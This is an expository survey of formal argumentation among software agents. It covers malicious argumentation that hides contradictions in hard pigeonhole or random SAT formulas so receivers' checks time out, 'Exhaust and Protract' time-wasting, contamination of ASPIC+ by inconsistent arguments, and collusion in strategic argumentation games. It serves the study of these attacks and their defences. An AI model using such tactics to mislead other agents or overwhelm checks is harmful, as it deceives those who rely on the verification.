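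The guarantees that Parsons and colleagues prove also depend on the agents' attitudes. They call an agent reliable if it can assert only what it would accept itself. An agent misleads another if it convinces the other of something it would not accept itself. A thoughtful and skeptical agent is reliable, so it cannot mislead anyone in this sense, but a confident and skeptical agent is not reliable. An honest agent whose searches run out of time can therefore mislead another without intending to. In their 2003 paper, Parsons and colleagues prove that if two agents are both thoughtful and skeptical, one convinces the other of p only if p is acceptable to both after the dialogue. The proof assumes that both have finished their searches, and they concede that the result does not prevent lying.

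Other frameworks make the same assumption. Xydis and colleagues summarise Henry Prakken's results on persuasion dialogues, which show that the winner is the side that the exchanged arguments favour. The results apply to finite dialogues that are "logically completed", meaning that whenever the public statements allow an argument that defeats another, some agent has put it forward. In classical logic, confirming that no such argument is missing includes ruling out attackers, which is hard even for a single argument. D'Agostino and Modgil note that the consistency results for ASPIC+ also tacitly assume unlimited resources, and they propose a version of ASPIC+ for agents that cannot construct every argument.

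## How can an agent exploit checks that others cannot finish?

A dishonest agent can deliberately mislead another by sending arguments that it expects the other to be unable to check. *Pitfalls in Practical Open Multi Agent Argumentation Systems* (Kuipers and Denzinger, 2010) calls this malicious argumentation and defines it as adding superfluous complexity to information to overwhelm another agent's capacity to reason. The paper addresses open systems, such as electronic marketplaces, where agents cannot assume that the others are honest. An honest agent can also mislead another by accident if its search runs out of time.

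Most research on dishonest agents deals with lying and withholding information. Kontarinis and Toni (2015), in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, define lying as making statements one does not believe, and hiding as withholding relevant statements one does believe. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, in *Strategic Argumentation*, study competitive dialogues in which two players take turns contributing arguments, each trying to settle the issue the way it prefers. An agent that falls for a lie or an omission lacks information that more computing power would not supply, whereas the victim of malicious argumentation has the whole argument and lacks only the time to find the fault.

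A dishonest agent can combine these methods. If it knowingly sends a contradictory support, it is also lying, because it cannot believe all the premises. But it can instead send true premises with a claim that does not follow from them, and then the other agents will find no false premise, however well informed they are.

### Supporting and attacking without a sound argument

Denzinger's *Malicious Argumentation* lists two uses for such arguments. An agent can support a claim for which it has no sound argument, or attack an argument that has no sound attacker. Both uses rely on a set H of premises that contradict one another in a way the receiver cannot find within its time limit.

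H is inconsistent, so it entails everything, including that the road is dry (¬q in the rain example). The receiver would immediately reject {r, ¬r} as the support, but it cannot finish checking whether H is consistent or whether H entails ¬q. If the receiver accepts whatever it cannot finish checking, it will accept the argument that the road is dry.

The sender could have asserted ¬q directly, but then anyone with evidence of a wet road could attack that premise. H can be written entirely in letters that nobody else uses, so the other agents have no beliefs that conflict with its premises. In a system that allows attacks only on premises, such as the one by Parsons and colleagues, they would have to use some of H's premises against the rest, which requires finding the contradiction.

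The sender can easily evade a filter that refuses any argument whose support and claim have no letter in common. It replaces any clause K in H with the two clauses K∨q and K∨¬q. Together these are equivalent to K, so the support is still contradictory, but it now mentions q.

For the second use, Denzinger describes an attack on a formula as a set of formulas that together contradict it. H contradicts every formula, so it can attack anything. The rules forbid an attacking set that contradicts itself, but the receiver cannot finish checking whether H does.

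In the earlier rain graph, the camera reading C defends A against B, so the grounded extension is {C, A}. Suppose the camera reading is now open to dispute, and a dishonest agent uses H to build an argument M against it. Nothing attacks M, so C is defeated. A and B still attack each other, so the grounded extension is {M} and the agents no longer draw any conclusion about the rain. If the dishonest agent also builds an argument N against A's premise p, both of B's attackers are defeated. The grounded extension becomes {M, N, B}, and the agents conclude that it did not rain. Once they accept H, its contradiction may also affect conclusions unrelated to the road.

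### The pigeonhole formula

A contradiction can be obvious to a person and still very hard for a program to find. The standard example states that n+1 pigeons sit in n holes and no two share a hole. It has one letter for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, so n(n+1) letters in all, where xᵢⱼ means that pigeon i is in hole j. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) gives the usual two kinds of clause:

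- For each pigeon i, the clause xᵢ₁ ∨ xᵢ₂ ∨ … ∨ xᵢₙ puts it in at least one hole. There are n+1 of these.
- For each hole k and each pair of pigeons i and j, the clause ¬xᵢₖ ∨ ¬xⱼₖ keeps them from sharing it. There are n(n+1)/2 pairs and n holes, which makes n · n(n+1)/2 clauses.

For two holes and three pigeons, this gives six letters and nine clauses. The contradiction is easy to find because, whichever hole pigeon 1 is in, the other two pigeons must share the remaining hole. With ten holes there are 110 letters and 561 clauses, and with 40 holes there are 1,640 letters and 32,841 clauses.

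Most SAT solvers work in a way that corresponds to resolution, a proof system whose single rule infers b∨c from a∨b and ¬a∨c. When such a solver learns a clause from a failed set of choices, that clause follows from earlier ones by resolution. Its complete run on a contradictory formula therefore contains a resolution proof of the contradiction, so the solver needs at least as many steps as the shortest such proof, however it picks letters.

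Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the formulas' length. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) describes the lower bound as exponential, which is true in terms of the number of holes. The formula's length grows roughly with the cube of that number, so the bound grows slower than exponentially in the formula's length.

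The formula is hard for resolution because the contradiction depends on counting. To show that n+1 pigeons do not fit in n holes, a proof has to show that n pigeons do not fit in n−1 holes, and so on down. Clauses express such statements awkwardly, and *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* explains that every resolution proof of the contradiction has to use extremely long clauses at some point. One such proof shows, for each k, that the first k pigeons cannot all fit in any set of k−1 holes. It needs a separate clause for each set of holes, which makes 2ⁿ clauses, or 1,024 for ten holes and about 1.1 trillion for 40.

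### Can the sender find formulas that are hard enough?

A dishonest agent can get hard formulas from Haken's theorem, which identifies specific formulas that are hard for resolution and does not depend on an unproven conjecture. NP-completeness is a worst-case result and does not identify such formulas. Haken's theorem applies only to resolution, but many of the solvers an agent might use rely on resolution.

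The theorem still does not determine how large the formula must be to defeat a particular solver. An early explicit version of the lower bound is ½ · (3/2)^(n²/50m) steps for m pigeons and n holes. With 41 pigeons and 40 holes, that is less than one step. The bound passes a trillion steps only at about 3,500 holes, when the formula has over 20 billion clauses and is far too long to send. Later proofs improved the bound, but the sender would still do better to test the formula than to rely on the theorem. If the sender knows which solver the receiver uses, it can run that solver on larger and larger formulas until one exceeds the time limit.

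A better objection is that some methods handle this particular formula easily. A program that can add up constraints needs only a few lines to show that the pigeons take up at least n+1 places while the holes have room for at most n. Other methods exploit the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable, and so are the holes. *Solving SAT By Computing A Stable Set Of Points In Clusters* (2025) reports that if assignments that differ only by swapping pigeons or holes are grouped together, 2n+1 groups are enough to prove the contradiction for n holes, which is 81 groups for 40 holes.

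A third method is extended resolution, which allows a proof to introduce new letters as abbreviations. Haken notes that these formulas have polynomial-length proofs in extended resolution. Each proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If some other pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon occupied. The new letters describe the resulting arrangement of n pigeons in n−1 holes, and the proof repeats the step until two pigeons share one hole. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) is about short proofs of the same contradiction in DRAT, a format that solvers use to record their proofs.

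A receiver with one of these methods can therefore defend itself against the textbook version of the formula, but the sender can change the formula. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* mentions several ways to encode "at most one pigeon per hole", and a program that recognises one may miss another. The sender can also change the number of pigeons. Raz reports in *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* that with n holes and any larger number of pigeons, every resolution proof has a length of at least about 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Adding pigeons, even a million for a hundred holes, makes the contradiction more obvious to a person but does not give resolution a short proof in general.

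A stronger proof system doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution*, studies a version that writes each pigeon's hole as a binary number, using a proof system that can also reason about whether sums of letters are odd or even. The preprint, written with substantial assistance from Claude and GPT models, proves that this system also needs exponentially long proofs. But the explicit bound starts at 2³² holes, where the usual encoding would need about 4 × 10²⁸ clauses, too many for a dishonest agent to send.

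The sender can also write clauses with no recognisable pattern, choosing three different letters at random for each clause and negating each letter with probability 1/2. A given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8. With 1,000 letters and 6,000 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴⁶. The sender can therefore be practically certain that the premises contradict one another without finding the contradiction. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for random lists with this ratio of clauses to letters, the shortest resolution proof almost always grows exponentially with the number of letters. Counting and symmetry offer no obvious help, because the list has no regular structure.

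This answers the objection for an agent that accepts arbitrary propositional formulas and checks them with a resolution-based solver. If the agents have agreed to use only Horn clauses, they can't use either family, because the pigeonhole family and most random lists contain clauses with more than one unnegated letter.

### The timeout rule

Since the receiver cannot finish every check, it needs a rule for the arguments that exceed its limit. It can accept them, reject them or leave them undecided.

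Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent receives 900 valid arguments from honest agents and 100 defective ones from dishonest agents. The check exceeds the time limit for 45 of the honest agents' arguments (5%) and 80 of the dishonest agents' arguments (80%). Whenever a check finishes, its answer is correct.

| Timeout rule | Defective arguments accepted | Valid arguments rejected | Arguments left undecided |
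|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| reject | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| leave undecided | 0 | 0 | 125 |

If the agent accepts unfinished arguments, about 8% of everything it accepts is defective. Rejecting them looks better here, unless losing a valid argument does nearly twice as much harm as admitting a defective one. But this depends on how common dishonesty is. If only 10 of the 1,000 arguments are dishonest, the agent admits 8 defective arguments by accepting unfinished ones, and loses about 50 valid arguments by rejecting them. Accepting is then better unless admitting a defective argument does more than six times as much harm as losing a valid one.

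Such averages make the accept rule look better than it is. A dishonest agent chooses where to use its argument, so a single defective attack on the deciding argument can do more damage than eight random errors. Dishonest agents are also likely to send more hard arguments once they learn that the receiver accepts them.

Denzinger objects that always rejecting would make the agent turn down valid arguments and become more and more isolated. The losses could grow partly because agents build on what others have established. At the invented rate of 5%, an agent that needs ten earlier arguments to follow a later one has about a 40% chance of having rejected at least one of them.

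A dishonest agent can also exploit the reject rule. Suppose a conference has 41 sessions in the same hour and 40 rooms, and let u mean that some session must move to another day. An honest planner argues for u from the premises that each session is in one of the rooms or u is true, and that no two sessions share a room. The argument is valid, and its premises are consistent because they allow u to be true. But to confirm that they entail u, the receiver must add ¬u, which leaves the pigeonhole formula with 40 holes.

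Now a dishonest agent asserts ¬u, that every session can stay where it is. The receiver can check this one-premise argument at once. Checking the planner's counterargument takes longer than the time limit allows, so the receiver rejects it and the false claim stands. The dishonest agent succeeds without sending a complicated formula because it picked a claim whose refutation is hard to check.

The third rule, leaving the argument undecided, avoids both kinds of mistake but may not produce a decision. Suppose M, the dishonest argument against the camera reading, is undecided. If the agent ignores M when it evaluates C, it is in effect rejecting M. If it lets M count against C, it cannot accept C, and without C it cannot choose between A and B. An agent that benefits from delay, such as one that wants a road to stay open while others discuss closing it, can then delay the decision with a single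 argument that nobody can finish checking.

A longer time limit mainly helps with arguments from honest agents, because the difficulty of those arguments does not depend on the limit. The sender of a pigeonhole formula can respond to a longer limit by adding a hole. Going from 40 holes to 41 lengthens the formula by less than 8% but doubles the number of clauses in the resolution proof described above.

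### Exhaust and Protract

A dishonest agent can also plan several moves together. In 2017, Kuipers and Denzinger extended their earlier work from single tactics to malicious argumentation strategies, which are meant to manipulate the outcome of a whole decision process with resource limits. They show that one such strategy, which they call Exhaust and Protract, can change the result in a decision-making example. This establishes that the manipulation is possible, but a single example cannot establish how often it would succeed or how well it would work against agents that expect it.

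An agent can achieve more with a sequence of moves than with a single one. Suppose several agents have an hour of computation to decide whether to close a road, and each check may take up to five minutes. When the hour ends, they act on whatever arguments they have accepted. A dishonest agent first offers an argument for keeping the road open. It is easy to check and meets all three conditions, but one of its premises is false. Before anyone can respond, the agent sends twelve arguments that are too hard to check. The others spend five minutes on each before rejecting it, so they have no time left to check the counterargument to the first argument.

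The reject rule does not prevent this, because the twelve arguments serve the sender by taking up time, even if no one accepts them. Twelve valid arguments that are equally hard to check would use up the same hour, so an agent that later found them all correct would have no proof that anything was wrong.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Kuipers and Denzinger also discuss defences, and point out that malicious argumentation is inherently difficult to detect. For example, the conference planner's honest argument contains the same pigeonhole formula that a dishonest agent might use, because the planner really is trying to fit too many things into too few places. A receiver that treated the formula as a sign of dishonesty would reject the planner's argument for the wrong reason.

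The definition also suggests testing whether an argument's complexity is superfluous. If the argument has a much simpler equivalent, the sender might have complicated it on purpose. But finding out whether a formula has a short equivalent is itself difficult. This has the form of a Σ2p problem, since some short formula must agree with the long one under every assignment. Even if the receiver finds a simpler version, the sender may be innocent, because programs that generate premises from a database often produce redundant formulas, and an honest agent may not have had time to simplify them.

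*Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019), which studies another kind of deception, notes a similar difficulty in that it is "not trivial" to tell faking from an innocent failure to settle one's beliefs. In its proposed method, an agent compares what another agent has announced in public with a model of the other's private arguments, including which of them the other knows to be factual. A model of the sender's beliefs would not be enough to prove malicious argumentation, because the receiver would also have to know what the sender had computed. An honest agent may send a contradictory support because its consistency check ran out of time, and the argument would look the same as one with a deliberate contradiction.

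A sender's record may provide some evidence. Kontarinis and Toni define attributes of a user's behaviour in a debate to help identify liars and those who hide information. A similar attribute for complexity could be the share of a sender's arguments that exceed the time limit. If 5% of honest arguments exceed it, as in the invented example, the probability that 12 of an agent's 20 arguments would do so by chance is about two in a hundred billion. An agent with that record is sending unusually hard arguments, but that may be because it handles the timetables. A dishonest agent can also keep its record clean by sending easy, valid arguments until the one occasion that matters.

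Denzinger calls malicious argumentation a serious threat to systems in which agents argue with one another. The reasoning is sound for open systems with an expressive logic and a time limit, but searches for the method by name find no documented case in a deployed system. Cases may exist under other names or have gone unnoticed, because the victim's log would record only that a check had timed out.

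## What goes wrong once an inconsistent argument is admitted?

An agent that accepts an argument with contradictory premises can lose conclusions unrelated to those premises. This happens because a contradiction entails every formula in classical logic, a principle called explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*. Given p and ¬p, one can derive any formula q in two steps. First, p entails p∨q, because an "or" statement is true if either part is. Then p∨q and ¬p together entail q. Both steps are useful on their own. For example, someone who knows that the keys are in the car or the kitchen, and then finds that they are not in the car, can use the second step to infer that they are in the kitchen.

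### Five tests for an outcome

*On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) proposed three "rationality postulates", conditions that the accepted conclusions of a rule-based system should meet. Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne later added non-interference and crash resistance, which matter most when the strict rules come from classical logic.

| Postulate | Test |
|---|---|
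| Direct consistency | No extension's conclusions include both a formula and its negation. |
| Closure | If an extension's conclusions meet all the conditions of a strict rule, they include the rule's conclusion. |
| Indirect consistency | Applying the strict rules to an extension's conclusions, as often as possible, never produces a formula and its negation. |
| Non-interference | Adding information that shares no letters with the old information leaves all conclusions about the old letters unchanged. |
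| Crash resistance | No body of information makes the outcome the same whatever unrelated information the agent adds to it. |

Caminada and Amgoud illustrate the first three with a man called John. He wears what looks like a wedding ring, so by default he is married. He often stays out late with his friends, so by default he is a bachelor. By two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not. In an early version of ASPIC, the predecessor of ASPIC+, only the arguments for "John has a wife" and "John has no wife" attack each other. Under grounded semantics, the agent accepts both that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but concludes nothing about whether he has a wife.

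This outcome is directly consistent, since neither accepted formula is the negation of the other. It fails closure, because the agent accepts "married" without "has a wife". It also fails indirect consistency, because applying the two strict rules to the agent's conclusions produces a contradiction.

The remedy is to add the reversed form of each strict rule, such as "a man without a wife is not married". The agent can then argue from "bachelor" to "no wife" to "not married", and so attack the default conclusion that John is married. With these rules, ASPIC+ accepts only the ring and the late nights under grounded semantics.

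ASPIC+ needs the reversed rules because it does not let an argument attack the conclusion of a strict step. Caminada and Wu, in *On the Limitations of Abstract Argumentation*, show why such attacks are a problem. In their example, John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a tandem, which has two seats. If Mary and Suzy ride, it follows strictly that John does not. If the argument for John riding could attack that conclusion, and likewise for the other two, the three arguments would defend one another, and one preferred extension would include all three.

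### An unrelated dispute removes a conclusion

ASPIC+ can satisfy the first three postulates and still violate non-interference. D’Agostino and Modgil show this with an example in which the strict rules are those of classical logic. Inside a formula, ⊃ means "if … then", while → marks a strict rule and ⇒ a defeasible one.

The agent starts with two ordinary premises. The first is that the thermometer shows frost (t), and the second is that if a lorry has salted the road, the road is not slippery (q⊃¬s). The agent also has the default rule that if the thermometer shows frost, the road is normally slippery (t ⇒ s), and it uses this rule to argue from t to s. Nothing attacks this argument, because t, s and q⊃¬s are consistent, so they cannot yield ¬t or ¬s. The procedure for the grounded extension therefore accepts s in its first round.

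The agent then hears about a dispute over a café. It adds the premises k (Kim says that the café is open), r (Kim is reliable) and ¬p (the café is closed), and the default rule k, r ⇒ p. None of this shares a letter with what the agent knew about the road, but it allows a new argument:

1. k, r ⇒ p. The café is open, because Kim says so and is reliable.
2. ¬p → ¬p∨q. The café is closed, so either it is closed or a lorry has salted the road.
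3. p, ¬p∨q → q. The café is open, so a lorry has salted the road.
4. q, q⊃¬s → ¬s. The road is therefore not slippery.

This argument attacks the default conclusion s. The argument for s cannot attack back, because ¬s is the conclusion of a strict step. If the agent has no preferences between arguments, the attack succeeds.

| Argument | What attacks it |
|---|---|
| s, by default from t | the argument for ¬s |
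| p, by default from k and r | the premise ¬p |
| the premise ¬p | the argument for p |
| ¬s, from both p and ¬p | the argument for p, and the premise ¬p |

The procedure now begins with k, r, t and q⊃¬s, because nothing in this small graph attacks them. These arguments attack nothing themselves, so they defend no others and the procedure stops. The agent no longer accepts that the road is slippery, although it has learned nothing about the road.

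Step 2 works with any formula in place of q, so the agent can derive ¬t, ¬k and the negation of every other ordinary premise from the same contradiction. If it builds all these arguments, its grounded extension contains only logical truths. If t were an axiom, it would stay in the extension, but s would not.

The agent has to look at the whole argument to see that it uses both p and ¬p, because the conditions of each strict step are consistent. Caminada (2017) points out in *Rationality Postulates* that forbidding strict rules with contradictory conditions therefore does not solve the problem.

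### Preferred semantics helps only sometimes

Preferred semantics restores s in this example. One preferred extension contains the argument for p and another contains the premise ¬p. Both attack the inconsistent argument, so s belongs to every preferred extension.

Caminada gives a case where this fails. John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it doesn't, and a forecaster predicts rain. The two claims about the coffee combine into an inconsistent argument against rain. If John and Mary each add that they are unreliable, the argument that John is unreliable rests on John's word, so it defeats both itself and his claim about the sugar. No extension can include this argument, and no other argument defeats it, so no extension can include his claim about the sugar either. The same goes for Mary. No acceptable argument then defeats the inconsistent one, and the agent stops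 believing the forecast.

Caminada, in *Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems*, imagines malicious people feeding such statements to a robot, and warns of "a total crash of the robot's inference capabilities". They would not need a pigeonhole formula, because the framework never checks whether an argument is consistent. Every statement in the example is short, and anyone can see the contradiction.

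### A missing counterargument

In D'Agostino and Modgil's second example, the agent ends up with a contradiction because it builds too few arguments. The premises are p, p⊃q and p⊃¬q. Let p mean that today is a public holiday and q that the bus runs. According to one timetable, the bus runs on holidays, and according to another it doesn't.

The agent builds an argument for q from the first timetable and an argument for ¬q from the second. Both claims are conclusions of strict steps, so neither argument can attack the other. The conflict produces an attack only if the agent also builds counterarguments against the premises:

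| Support | Claim | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| p, p⊃q | ¬(p⊃¬q) | the second timetable |
| p, p⊃¬q | ¬(p⊃q) | the first timetable |
| p⊃q, p⊃¬q | ¬p | today is a holiday |

If the agent has all three arguments and no preferences, every premise has an attacker and every attacker is attacked too. The grounded extension then contains none of the premises, and the agent concludes nothing about the bus. If the agent runs out of time before building any of the three, its graph has no attacks. The grounded extension then includes both q and ¬q, which violates direct consistency.

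Without preferences, any one of the counterarguments is enough to prevent this, but the outcome depends on which one the agent builds. The agent accepts that the bus runs if it builds only the first, that the bus doesn't run if it builds only the second, and that today is not a holiday if it builds only the third. With preferences, an attack fails if the counterargument is weaker than the premise it targets. The conditions that ASPIC+ places on preferences ensure that at least one of the three attacks succeeds, but the agent may need to build all three counterarguments to find one that does.

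Letting arguments attack strict conclusions would not remove the problem. The arguments for q and ¬q would then attack each other, and a cautious agent would accept neither. But it would still accept all three premises, which together imply a contradiction. The outcome would therefore be directly consistent but indirectly inconsistent.

### Which failure can a dishonest agent provoke?

The café example fails because the graph contains an argument it shouldn't, and the timetable example fails because the graph lacks arguments it needs. More computing time fixes only the second failure. An agent with unlimited resources would build all three counterarguments about the bus, but it would also build every inconsistent argument that the café dispute makes possible.

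A dishonest agent can cause both problems by asserting two claims that contradict each other. If the framework has a consistency condition, the agent must also hide the contradiction, which it can do through malicious argumentation.

The dishonest agent can make the receiver miss a counterargument even if each argument it sends is easy to check. For example, the agent can assert the clauses of a large pigeonhole formula as separate premises. Each clause is consistent, entails itself and takes almost no time to check. To attack one of them, the receiver has to derive its negation from the others, which is as hard as finding the contradiction in the whole formula. A receiver that evaluates only the arguments it has built will accept every clause, and its accepted conclusions will be indirectly inconsistent without its knowing. It could refuse any premise until it has finished searching for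 attackers, but then it would also refuse many premises from honest agents.

The timetable example suggests a subtler use. A dishonest agent that wants others to believe the bus runs can send them the first counterargument and use up their time before they build the other two. The receivers' conclusions are then consistent, so testing them for consistency would not reveal the missing counterarguments.

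### Filtering out inconsistent arguments

The most direct way to prevent contamination is to delete every inconsistent argument before applying the semantics. In ASPIC+, this means testing whether an argument's premises, intermediate conclusions and final conclusion are all consistent together. The café argument fails this test because it contains both p and ¬p, and once it is deleted, nothing attacks s.

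Caminada reports that Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski proved in 2015 that this filter satisfies all five postulates when there are no preferences. They also found that it can violate consistency and closure when the agent compares arguments by their last default rules.

Filtering out arguments with inconsistent premises requires the full consistency check again. Besnard and Hunter's definition of an argument already includes this filter as its first condition. In *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, D'Agostino and Modgil object that agents with limited resources cannot check every argument for consistency, even in propositional logic.

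How the filter fails then depends on what the agent does with arguments whose check did not finish. If the agent keeps them, an inconsistent argument with a well-hidden contradiction stays in the graph and can contaminate it as before. If the agent deletes them, it may also delete consistent arguments, and the proof that filtering preserves closure no longer applies. For example, if the agent accepts a and b, which together strictly entail c, but has deleted the argument for c because the check took too long, its conclusions are not closed.

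Caminada found a similar problem with another filter, one that deletes self-defeating arguments. Suppose that John says he is unreliable. If he is unreliable, it follows strictly that his statement is no reason to believe that he is. If the agent deletes the argument for this consequence because the argument defeats itself, the agent accepts that John is unreliable but not what follows from it.

Filtering out inconsistent arguments also leaves some contamination. In another example from D'Agostino and Modgil, s is a premise and e supports ¬s by default, but the argument from e is weaker than s, so its attack fails. The agent then adds an irrelevant premise g and a rule g ⇒ p. Since p and e together entail e, the agent can build a longer argument that infers e from p and e before applying the same default rule. If the preference order does not compare this longer argument with s, its attack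 succeeds, because an attack fails only when the attacker is weaker than its target. The agent then loses s from its grounded extension. The longer argument is consistent, and only a test for superfluous premises would remove it.

Filtering out inconsistent arguments does not help in the timetable example either. All five arguments about the bus are consistent, so the filter keeps them, and the agent still has to build the counterarguments.

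### Weakening the strict rules

Another approach is to restrict the strict rules so that they can't derive every conclusion from a contradiction. *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (Grooters and Prakken, 2016) allows a strict step only if some consistent subset of its conditions entails its conclusion. It also forbids one strict step directly after another. The café argument violates the second restriction at step 3. Compressing it into a single step from p, ¬p and q⊃¬s to ¬s violates the first, because no consistent subset of these formulas entails ¬s.

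This repair checks consistency at each step instead of across the whole argument, which can make the check harder. Deciding whether some consistent subset of a list of formulas entails a conclusion is the same problem as finding a support in a knowledge base, which is Σ2p-complete. A sender can reduce the work by naming the subset, but the receiver must still check that the subset is consistent and entails the conclusion. According to Caminada's review, Grooters and Prakken prove only properties weaker than the five postulates.

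A paraconsistent logic can avoid the consistency check because explosion does not hold in it. Borg and Straßer, in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, study how to keep conclusions stable when someone adds irrelevant information. According to D'Agostino and Modgil's summary of the result, a class of "pre-relevant" logics avoids contamination without a filter, but classical logic is not in that class and still needs one. The result covers systems without preferences.

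Agents that use such a logic lose some classical inferences. Relevance logics, for example, usually give up reasoning by elimination, the step from p and ¬p∨q to q. Entailment isn't necessarily easier to check, either. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that R, one of the main relevance logics, is undecidable even for propositional formulas.

### Defeating an inconsistent argument with a logical truth

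Jesse Heyninck and Christian Straßer keep classical logic and change the attacks instead. In their system, an argument can attack several conclusions of another argument at once by showing that at least one of them is false. In the café example, ¬p∨¬¬p is a logical truth that implies p and ¬p are not both true, so an argument for it would defeat any argument that uses both p and ¬p. Nothing can attack a logical truth, so the grounded extension would include this argument, which would defend s against the inconsistent one.

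The agent no longer filters out inconsistent arguments, but to defeat one it has to derive a logical truth. For a contradiction hidden among hundreds of premises, this formula is the claim that at least one of the premises is false, and proving it amounts to proving the premises inconsistent. The agent therefore still has to check consistency, now by searching for a counterargument. If it doesn't complete the search in time, it keeps the inconsistent argument. D'Agostino and Modgil's own repair, Dialectical ASPIC+, also defeats inconsistent arguments by deriving a contradiction from them.

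Heyninck and Straßer's guarantees hold only for grounded semantics, and their system leaves out attacks on inference steps. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, combine such attacks with a record of which arguments strictly support which others. An agent that rejects a strict conclusion but accepts all but one of the arguments supporting it must reject the remaining one, provided that none of the others is weaker. They report that the combination satisfies all five postulates under a version of preferred semantics, while allowing both preferences and attacks on inference steps. They believe it is the first ASPIC-style framework to do so without ASPIC+'s ban on attacking strict conclusions.

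Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Cramer and Friese found that an earlier framework of this type, by Cramer and Bhadra, can violate closure. The violation went unnoticed because one of the framework's proofs overlooked strict rules without conditions. Cramer and Friese's own result assumes that the graph contains the arguments for all strict consequences, so it gives no guarantee to an agent that stops building arguments at a time limit.

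## Does computational hardness also hinder the manipulator?

In the exploits described so far, the receiver has to do the hard computation. But a manipulator may also have to solve hard problems, such as working out which arguments to reveal and when. If this planning is hard enough, it might discourage manipulation.

### Games with private arguments

Strategic argumentation games model this planning. A proponent and an opponent argue about one claim. Each has a private set of arguments or rules, and both can use those in a public pool. They take turns adding to the pool from their private sets. Each move must change the outcome in the mover's favour, and a player who cannot make such a move loses. One move may contain several arguments, and nobody can take an argument back.

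In the symmetric version, the opponent has to establish the negation of the claim. In the asymmetric version, it only has to stop the proponent from establishing the claim, like the defence in a criminal trial.

Anything a player reveals becomes available to the other side. In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues illustrate this with a murder suspect whose ID card turned up near the victim. The suspect says someone had stolen the card, and later adds that he was at a certain facility at the time of the murder. Nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the prosecutor can now refute the theft story.

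We can retell a small game from the overview by Governatori and colleagues as a dispute about whether a road is passable. Both players know that the road is on the winter map. Only the proponent knows about the ploughing contract, and only the opponent knows about the snow and the lorry driver. All the rules are defeasible.

| Who has the rule | Reason | Conclusion | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| proponent | the road is on the winter map | passable | nothing |
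| proponent | it snowed, and the council has a contract for ploughing after snow | passable | the snow rule |
| opponent | it snowed | not passable | the map rule |
| opponent | a lorry driver turned back | not passable | nothing |

If two rules disagree and neither beats the other, they cancel out and establish nothing.

The proponent starts with the map. In the symmetric version, the opponent must establish that the road is not passable. The driver's report would only cancel the map rule, so the opponent plays the snow rule, which beats the map rule. This makes the snow public, and the proponent combines it with the ploughing contract to show that the road is passable. The opponent loses because its only remaining move is the driver's report, which would cancel the ploughing rule without establishing anything.

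The overview's account of the symmetric version ends there, but the opponent had a better move. If it plays the snow and the driver's report together, the ploughing rule beats the snow rule but not the driver's report. The proponent cannot re-establish its claim, so the opponent wins. The opponent could not have known this in advance because it had not heard of the contract.

In the asymmetric version, the opponent can win with the driver's report alone. The report cancels the map rule, and the proponent cannot use the ploughing contract because nobody has mentioned snow.

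### Why choosing a move is hard

Governatori and colleagues proved in 2014 that deciding whether a player has a legal move is NP-complete. In the logic they used, an agent can work out everything that follows from a given set of rules in time proportional to the set's size, so the difficulty is choosing which private rules to play.

Their proof translates a problem about which intentions an agent should give up to meet its obligations. The later overview gives a more direct proof from satisfiability, similar to the one for preferred extensions in assumption-based argumentation. In this proof, the player chooses between two private default rules for each letter x, one concluding x and the other concluding ¬x, which cancel out if it plays both. The player has a legal move exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. With 40 letters, there are about a trillion ways to choose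 one rule per letter, though each takes almost no time to check.

A player cannot avoid the choice by always revealing as much or as little as possible. In one example from the 2014 paper, the proponent can derive its claim directly or through an intermediate conclusion c. The longer derivation helps the opponent, who can use c in an argument against the claim. In another, the opponent can derive c without help, so the proponent does better to add a rule for ¬c, which blocks the opponent's argument in advance.

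The choice is no easier when players can contribute only facts, as they might in a dispute over whether a firm has followed published regulations, where all the rules are public. The overview translates any game with private rules into a game where only facts are private. It makes each private rule public but adds a condition, and the player keeps the fact that satisfies the condition private, so choosing facts is the same problem as choosing rules.

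The NP-completeness result also holds for the asymmetric version and for a rule-based form of ASPIC+ under grounded semantics. It covers only whether the player can change the outcome this turn, and a legal move may still lose the game, as in the snow example.

### Collusion, espionage and resistance

Players often act for someone else, as lawyers do, and may not act in their client's interests. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, studies two ways to corrupt a game by violating the privacy of the players' arguments. In collusion, both players secretly agree who will win and plan their moves so that the game looks normal. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's private arguments.

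Suppose a supplier sues a customer for payment under a contract. The customer's lawyer objects that the contract had expired, and the supplier's lawyer replies that the customer renewed it by email. The customer's lawyer answers that the email was forged. The supplier has no reply, so the customer wins.

Now suppose the customer's lawyer has taken a bribe. Along with the objection about the expiry date, the lawyer volunteers that, according to the customer's server logs, all such emails are genuine. When the supplier's lawyer mentions the renewal, the customer can no longer claim that the email was forged. The customer loses, and its lawyer appears to have run out of arguments. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) gives an abstract game with this structure.

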